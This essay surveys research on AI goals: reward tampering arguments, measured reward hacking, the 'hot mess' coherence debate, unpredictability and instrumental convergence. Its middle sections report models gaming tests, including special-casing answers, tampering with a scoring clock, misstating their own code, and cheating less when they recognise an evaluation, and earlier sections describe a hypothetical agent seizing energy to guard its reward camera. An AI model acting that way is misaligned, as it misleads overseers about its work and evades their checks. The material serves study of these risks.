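Nobody knows in general whether training with rewards produces an agent that wants reward. Humans are some evidence that it needn't. A monk may refuse a drug that he believes would feel better than any meditation, because he knows it would change what he cares about. But some human desires aren't learned, so humans are an imperfect guide to a system that training has shaped from the start.

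Some tasks also seem to require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. Suppose an agent gets fifty attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to guess what produces the reward in each game, test its guesses and act on the best one. We would predict much the same moves whether it wanted the reward for its own sake or for some other reason, such as enjoying winning as a person might.

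### Guarding one number for ever

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that making the signal an accurate report on the world wouldn't be enough to avoid the problem in a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an example in an article on The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it can't tell from experience which of the two it should try to raise.

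A simple experiment would settle whether the agent's reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so it then concentrates on what the camera sees and has no further reason to care about the state of the world that the box reports.

The full argument rests on six assumptions, each of which might fail for some kinds of agent.

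| Assumption | An agent for which it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward | One that only has to win at chess and never needs to think about reward |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts on them rationally | One whose training keeps it close to imitating people |
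| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward follows the physical signal | One that has never observed anything except chessboards |
| Testing that idea costs it little | One that cares only about the next few minutes |
| If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | One sealed in a room with its operator until the task is over |
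| It can probably beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible | One that is not much more capable than people |

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt in a narrow task. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one involving a computer, its memory and the building it stands in. An agent that works in the physical world needs to know about computers and buildings anyway, so it has less reason to dismiss the more complex theory.

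Even if all six assumptions hold, an agent that controls its camera still has reason to protect it, because it wants the camera to show a 1 for as long as possible and something could always damage it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 every year until that happens. If the risk is 1% a year, it can expect about 100 years of reward. If it cuts the risk to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000 years, and at 0.01% about 10,000.

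Bostrom's AI gained less than a thousandth by recounting its ten paperclips. But here, every tenfold cut in the risk multiplies the expected reward by ten, so there is no obvious point to stop. Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers to the camera. They expect the agent to want all the usable energy on Earth for a fortress around the camera, which would leave none for people to live on.

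The agent has a simple aim, which is to keep one number at 1, but its actions depend on what threatens that number. By Ashby's law, it may need a different response to each kind of threat, unless one defense, such as a thick enough wall, works against several. For example, deflecting an asteroid takes very different actions from outwitting a government, and the agent might have to do both to keep the camera's reading at 1.

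As with the paperclips, this conclusion depends on how far ahead the agent looks and on whether expansion makes success more likely. An agent that cared only about the coming year would gain only about 1% by removing the 1% risk. If the agent could hide the camera where nobody would look, seizing the power grid would only draw attention. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's last assumption is meant to deal with this, because an agent that is sure to win has less to fear from attention, but an agent that is only fairly sure still has a reason to avoid it.

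### How often do current models cheat?

Current AI systems already take shortcuts, though much smaller ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report found frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, a model tampered with the clock that the scoring program used.

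Cheating is hard to count, because a model that passes a test by a trick can look just like one that did the work. Zhong and colleagues solved this by changing a test in existing programming tasks so that it contradicted the written instructions, which meant a model could pass only by cheating. For example, the task might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the program to classify 7 as not prime. A model could cheat by adding a special line that gives the wrong answer for 7. In the main experiments, the researchers told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

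GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks but 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming puzzles. On the software tasks, models that did better on the ordinary versions generally cheated more on the impossible ones. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less.

A wish to save effort doesn't explain this behaviour well, because a system aiming for a high score may put a lot of work into avoiding the task. Some models wrote programs that counted how often a test had called them, so that they could give two different answers to the same question, when they could have pointed out the contradiction in a sentence. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents had put great effort into learning how an evaluation scored them.

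Small changes to the situation had large effects. On a set of puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On a set of software tasks, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers let it end the task and call for a human. The rate for o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. In many cases, the OpenAI models may therefore have cheated because they had to keep trying tasks they could identify as impossible.

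Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, examined the effect of training on specification gaming. Their eight settings include several ordinary office jobs. In one, a model has to summarise a set of articles, but one file is empty, and the model knows that the check will accept any answer in the right format. In another, a sales agent on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count.

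The study compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would take a model from cheating in 10% of cases to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-programming settings and 301% in programming settings, perhaps because much of the training was on programming problems.

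Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. The later models also wrote more often about the features that made cheating possible, although the earlier ones may have noticed them without mentioning them.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced its cheating. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort, so a little reasoning may sometimes keep a model from taking the first answer that scores.

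### Cheating in newer models

Results from 2026 show that a more capable model can cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on impossible tasks, gives these rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
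| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction reduced cheating much more in the newer model. On the screen tasks, the older model cheated more often after being told not to, though that could be chance.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for them reported that the model successfully cheated in its training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. However, a few computer-use tasks in its training accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and related cheating spread to tasks outside its training. Anthropic then checked all its training tasks of this kind and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

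These findings fit the view that greater capability makes a model more able to cheat, while training largely determines whether it does. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests can increase both capability and the tendency to cheat, which would explain why the two rose together in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs. They can also move in opposite directions, as they did in Mythos Preview.

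Low rates have become harder to interpret, however. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. On one task, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

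peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions had at first looked honest because the model gave a false account of the numbers in its own code. On an ordinary benchmark task with a flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 also took advantage of the flaw. It seemed to exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and to be more honest mainly where it could recognise a trap.

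Anthropic's measurements suggest that such recognition is becoming more common. Its researchers examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that the company doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a falling rate of cheating could mean that models have become less inclined to take shortcuts, or that they have become better at noticing when a shortcut is part of a test.

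## Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently?

An agent is **coherent** to the degree that its actions serve one consistent set of goals. Suppose a woman learns Portuguese, sells her car and takes a second job at night. These actions look unrelated, but they all make sense if she wants to open a restaurant in Lisbon. If she then spends her savings on another car, that goal no longer explains everything she does, and we need a longer explanation. Similarly, if a model cheats in one run and does the same task honestly in the next, there may be no single goal that explains both runs.

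Coherence makes an agent's behaviour easier to summarise, however intricate its actions are, and makes its results easier to predict from its goals. If greater intelligence makes agents more coherent, a superintelligent system might do baffling things that all follow from a short statement of what it wants. There might be no such statement if greater intelligence makes agents less coherent.

### The hot mess hypothesis

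In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume the opposite, describing a superintelligent system that pursues one goal so single-mindedly that it takes over the world. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet but have inconsistent goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strict constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

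To test the hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them compiled a list of 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of the four, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein asked six others to rank them by coherence, considering how well pursuing one fixed goal would explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess". No participant knew the hypothesis or ranked the entities by both qualities.

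In general, the more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group considered it. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and notes that rankings of coherence differed wildly from person to person, although rankings of intelligence were similar. People may have interpreted the question about coherence differently.

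They may also have judged how easy an entity is to understand. As Sohl-Dickstein points out, crows could be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. One of the diagrams in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* uses a thermostat as an example of something very coherent and very unintelligent. A reader objected that a thermostat looks as if it pursues a goal only in a narrow range of circumstances. For example, a candle held under it can make it turn off the heating in a freezing room. A person who wanted to be warm would move the candle, so the person is much better at keeping the room warm even though the thermostat's behaviour is easier to summarise.

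The survey's instructions combined having few, simple goals with not working against oneself, but an entity can have either property without the other. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same simple resolution works against themselves. A company with a hundred products may have complicated goals without undermining any of them. If people mostly ranked the entities by how simple their goals were, the results suggest that more intelligent entities have more complicated goals, which is much less surprising than if they worked against themselves more.

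Even if intelligence reduces coherence, it could still make agents more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective ability of 9, while an agent with an ability of 100 that applies only 50% of it coherently has an effective ability of 50.

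### How much of a model's error is random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced people's opinions with a measurement. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average:

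error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error.

Incoherence over a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 for a model whose answers vary but average out to the right one.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
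| Stronger model | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Average of six answers from the weaker model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, the stronger model has higher incoherence than the weaker one, although its total error is 20 times smaller. Incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and real software problems from SWE-bench. They also included safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

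Each SWE-bench problem comes with unit tests, which check whether the model's code does particular things correctly. If the code passes a test in 60% of runs, the error is 0.4, the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.24. The incoherence is therefore 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, the same as the pass rate. Over many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. A high value means that many failures are on tests the model can pass in other runs.

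This measure doesn't depend on how the model reaches its result. Two programs that work in different ways count as identical if they pass the same tests, so a model could use a different plan every time and still have an incoherence of 0.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. For all the tasks and frontier models they measured, incoherence was higher on questions the model reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it was also higher on tasks where the model took more actions.

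Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the answers with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the scatter in answers could come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long argument could support any of them. Two of the hot mess paper's results fit this explanation. Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same incoherence at a given length of reasoning, and models from different developers tended to reason longest about the same questions. If this explanation is right, the finding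 would still help predict that failures on long tasks will vary from run to run, but it would reveal less about how the models work.

A model might also lose track of its instructions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes a coding agent that reads what a feature is for, works through many smaller requirements and then builds something that doesn't solve the original problem. The post proposes testing for this by repeating the forgotten information just before the model decides. If the failure disappears, the model had the right goal but lost track of it. The post doesn't report running this test, but predicts that this kind of forgetting would account for most of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured.

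Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model's answers vary more. Raising the reasoning budget in a model's settings slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think the models may have used the extra reasoning to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers had a much larger effect, as the last row of the table shows. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it has only one chance to do something like send an email.

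### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. This is because larger models had less bias at every level of difficulty, but their variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Two other model families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

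The paper's abstract says larger and more capable models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM calls this selective emphasis, since incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main settings show a clear link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, which measured people's opinions of AI models, not the models' behavior.

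The other is an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small neural networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that looks for the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical function. The function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The program moves downhill in small steps of equal length, and the networks learned from 20,000 of its paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

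Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. A tiny network that gets stuck halfway down the valley doesn't have that point as its goal, so a fall in bias needn't mean that a network has acquired a better goal. The variance in this experiment also differs from the variance in the others. The networks always chose the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so they would have followed the same path every time from the same starting point. Their variance came from differences between starting points, so it doesn't measure whether a system would act differently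 if it faced the same situation twice.

Sohl-Dickstein defends using such small systems and expects measurements like these to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Researchers have often found that the way errors shrink in small models predicts the errors of far larger ones, which is a good reason to make the measurements. But the best-known patterns of this kind concern a model's total error, and the balance between two parts of the error may not extrapolate as well.

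### Consistent errors and consistent goals

The dispute is partly about what "incoherence" means. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it hardly ever fails. RobertM asks why anyone should find this reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be a much better position to be in, because if the model did pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time.

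Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges an important exception to this answer. The measure compares a model's behaviour with a target that the researchers choose. If developers mistakenly train a system towards a harmful target and measure it against that same target, a system that pursues it perfectly has no error. Hägele and colleagues worry that badly chosen training goals would account for most of the failures of very capable models, as the other kinds of error shrink towards zero. Their results are therefore consistent with an AI that fills the world with paperclips because its developers rewarded it for making them, and with the reward hacking that current models already do.

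RobertM also complains that the paper ignores schemers, which only pretend to behave well. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. This is right when the system acts on its real goal. But if it behaved well whenever researchers tested it, they would not measure that bias.

Another reader points out that acting randomly can be intelligent. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an ideal player's moves would vary from game to game. This variation would count as incoherence under this measure only if the researchers took the moves as the outcome. If they recorded the player's average score over a thousand games, the results would hardly vary.

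The team accepted part of the criticism. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one member wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are related. Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper and said the team had written it too hastily.

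The revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence". The original said that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", while the revision says only that larger models' errors won't necessarily be more coherent. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, but the revised paper says this of their failures. Both versions of the paper predict that future AI will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The experiments support this prediction only weakly, because nearly all of them measured the scatter of answers to questions with a known right answer.

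### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Researchers can also look for coherence by asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model saw two descriptions at a time and had to choose the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and showed the descriptions in both orders.

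One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets did.

The researchers also tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Since models sometimes change their answers, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

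P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If the average utilities are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, including choices that the researchers had not used to calculate them. So one list of 500 averages and variances can stand in for about 125,000 possible comparisons, which is the kind of short summary that coherence makes possible.

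Larger models came closer to two other ideals of consistent choice. The value they placed on a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. They also tended to value some situations by their likely results. The second pattern largely disappeared when the researchers gave unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

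These are statements of preference, and an agent can rank things consistently without pursuing any of them. A film critic can rank 500 films consistently without wanting to make one. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, though the models still only had to state a choice, not act on it. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce with many options, but in a large minority of cases a model's free answer conflicted with its own ranking.

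The format of the questions may create some of the consistency. When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter whichever option it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers averaged the results from both orders of the options, which turns this habit into a 50–50 preference. They interpret the habit as indifference because utilities predict choices better after the averaging. A sceptic could reply that the habit might instead be a strange preference for the letter itself, and that averaging hides the difference.

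A harder problem is that a model can be consistent within one question format but inconsistent between formats. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They treat the choices as its real values and the denial as superficial, but the denial is also part of the model's behavior, so one set of goals would have to explain both.

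Changes in presentation had less effect. The rankings that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced stayed very similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long extracts from software projects. Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains this similarity. If so, greater capability may help models absorb one widely shared set of values more completely, without making them more likely to act on it.

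These results seem to conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues, who give an example in which Sonnet 4, asked about being disconnected, switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the data. The two studies also measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues counted all of a model's choices and asked for a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues measured the share of a model's errors that was random, often after long reasoning. Both trends can hold for the same models. In the table above, the stronger model's answers have one-fifteenth the variance of the weaker model's, so it is much more consistent overall, but its incoherence is higher because its bias is smaller by an even larger factor.

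## What can be predicted about the actions of a more intelligent system?

Even an agent with a single known goal can be hard to predict. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character a faster car than anyone has built, but has to think of a clever plan before the character can carry it out.

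### The next move and the final result

**Vinge's principle** is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in a field too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play at that level, so they couldn't have foreseen its moves by thinking about the board.

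One reader correctly objects that a person could, in principle, predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. Arbital limits its claim to people without machine aid. In practice, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

Nearly everyone could predict that Deep Blue would beat an amateur at chess, although nobody could predict its moves. This is an example of **Vingean uncertainty**, in which we are less sure of a smarter agent's next action but surer of the result.

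Being hard to predict isn't enough to win games. A second program, RandomBlue, could pick each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's legal moves in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move would then be the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

The forecasts match only because the observer can't tell which moves are good. Suppose that on every turn the observer gives a total probability of 5% to moves that would lose the game, because they might be brilliant. RandomBlue plays such a move on about one turn in 20, so it has only about a 13% chance of getting through 40 turns without one (0.95⁴⁰). Deep Blue looks further ahead and hardly ever plays one. An observer with unlimited computing power could also have ruled these moves out, and would then have made different forecasts for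 the two programs.

If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the move is probably better than it looks, because Deep Blue rated it above all the others. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

To predict the result, the observer has to know the agent's goal and whether anything equally capable opposes it, not just that the agent is intelligent. If Deep Blue played a copy of itself, the observer couldn't predict the moves or the winner.

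The problem must also be what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls rich, meaning that more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, though a game against a real person might be, because the opponent could be distracted or bribed. A problem with one hidden solution and no clues, such as the cyclist's padlock, isn't rich either. An observer could be almost certain that even a superintelligent system's first guess at the code would fail.

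### A proof and its assumptions

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction of Vinge's principle. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "decisions" means all of the system's decisions. To match the system, a person would have to predict what it would do in every situation. If nobody can do that, this shows only that everyone gets at least one decision wrong. Someone could predict 999 decisions out of 1,000 and still be far less intelligent than the system, if the remaining one required a brilliant idea. The proof doesn't show how many decisions will be surprising, or which.

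A more intelligent system's action is easy to predict when the best action is obvious. If a superintelligent system wants only to open a padlock quickly, and the code is on the label, a child can predict that it will dial the code, because the child would make the same decision.

The proof also assumes that the person makes predictions by thinking the problem through. If the system announced every action in advance and always did what it announced, anyone who wrote down the announcements could predict its actions. They could also copy those actions, but they would be relying on the system's intelligence, not matching it. The same would be true if they ran a second copy of the system. The proof therefore limits what people can predict unaided, but leaves open how much they could learn with the right tools.

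Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and claims only that they can't predict a more intelligent system's specific actions "precisely and consistently". One way to measure unpredictability is by how much an observer's beliefs change when the action happens. Yampolskiy suggests as a rough rule that this change is proportional to the gap in intelligence between system and observer. The rule can't hold in every field, since a larger gap makes no difference in noughts and crosses.

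Rough predictions can work even when exact ones fail. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life. For some of these, there is no faster way to work out the exact future than to run the whole process. Israeli and Goldenfeld still found simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour without the small details.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. The proof doesn't establish this, because an unforeseen action may be harmless. His better reason for concern is that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and most of them have bad side effects. The path to a win hardly matters in chess, but people who knew only that a system would find a cure for a disease would still want to know what it would do to the patients.

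### The best plan a person can see

People who can't predict a system's plan can still learn something from their own best plan. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains Yudkowsky's concept of efficiency. An agent is **efficient** relative to an observer if it never makes a real mistake that the observer could systematically predict.

This applies to beliefs as well as plans. A superintelligent system may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the system could use the same reasoning to correct the error. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

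An efficient agent's plan is at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as any plan an observer can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximizer will buy a wire factory and make a million paperclips. A friend points out that it could make five million by buying a steelworks. The friend can't be confident that it will buy the steelworks, because it may find something better, but has good reason to reject the first prediction. If the maximizer does buy the wire factory, either the steelworks had a hidden flaw or the wire factory will lead to far more paperclips than predicted.

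A more intelligent system will therefore do at least as well as the best plan a person can see, as long as the person is right about the system's goal. A short, crude plan that would work is good evidence of what a superintelligent system could achieve, but much weaker evidence of what it will do. An agent that cares only about the chance of success will choose an intricate plan over a simple one if doing so raises that chance from 99% to 99.9%. Even if some intricate plan has too many steps that could go wrong, the system need not fail, because it can use a simple plan instead if one would work.

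An efficient agent also can't have a predictable preference for simple or elaborate plans that makes it less successful, because that would be a systematic mistake. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* explains that an ordinary player already can't detect any tendency in a modern chess program's moves except a tendency to win. The metaphor is a machine that looks into the future and always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. It illustrates well how an efficient agent chooses, but exaggerates what the agent can do.

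Efficiency is a strong assumption. Companies don't meet it, since a company's share price often rises when it fires a chief executive whom investors had thought a bad choice for years. The AI models that failed at ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 didn't meet it either, since many people could finish the benchmark's games.

One reader of the Arbital article argues that a superintelligent system must be efficient at everything. If people could predict one of its errors, the system could too, and would correct it. But this assumes that the system is better than people at finding its own errors in every field, which is very close to the conclusion. Another reader objects that little of importance changes when a system becomes better than people in every way. Before then, a system might make obvious mistakes in one field and excellent but incomprehensible decisions in another, and observers would have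 to tell the two apart.

### Three routes to a prediction

Knowing the minimum result an agent will achieve is useful only to someone who knows what result the agent wants. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would pursue. If its designers can give it a stable goal, people can predict, even before the system exists, that it will pursue that goal. If it is made by copying a person's brain into a computer, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. If nobody knows its final goal, people may still be able to identify things that would help with almost any goal.

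Prediction from design would be the most informative, but developers train current systems instead of writing goals into them, and the evidence on how consistently these systems pursue goals is mixed. Prediction from inheritance doesn't directly apply either, because a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and isn't a copy of any one of them. Much of the debate is therefore about predictions that don't require knowing the final goal.

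**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. For example, a system that calculates digits of pi and one that makes paperclips could both benefit from more energy. Bostrom suggests that most intelligent agents would have reason to survive, keep their final goals, improve their thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources. He expects these predictions to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

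There are exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy. Greater intelligence isn't always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers might also have little use for more intelligence of its own.

Bostrom also cautions that instrumental convergence lets us predict what an agent will pursue, but not how it will pursue it. A system that wanted energy might get it through physics that nobody has discovered yet. The large-scale result could still be easier to foresee than the method. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom predicts that a superintelligent system would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but this prediction doesn't cover the design of its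 spacecraft.

### Would most agents seek power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney makes instrumental convergence more precise by treating an unknown goal as a random one. Suppose an agent has to choose between a door with only a parrot behind it and a door that lets it choose between a parrot and a bicycle. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes should think there is a 75% chance that it will choose the second door. There is a 50% chance that it prefers the bicycle, which it can get only through that door. If it prefers the parrot instead, it can get one through either door, so it picks at random.

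Tarsney defines one option as giving more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other allows and more. He proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the option that gives more power. Survival roughly meets this definition, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all it could do if it were dead. Free information meets it too, because the agent can ignore it.

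Real choices are rarely this clear. One plan might bring an agent more money and another more allies, and nobody can say which would give it more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do. It is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve any goal.

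The main recent criticism comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a thing can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and that agents can pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, the usefulness of power to AIs isn't enough to show that they threaten humanity in this way. They must also want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

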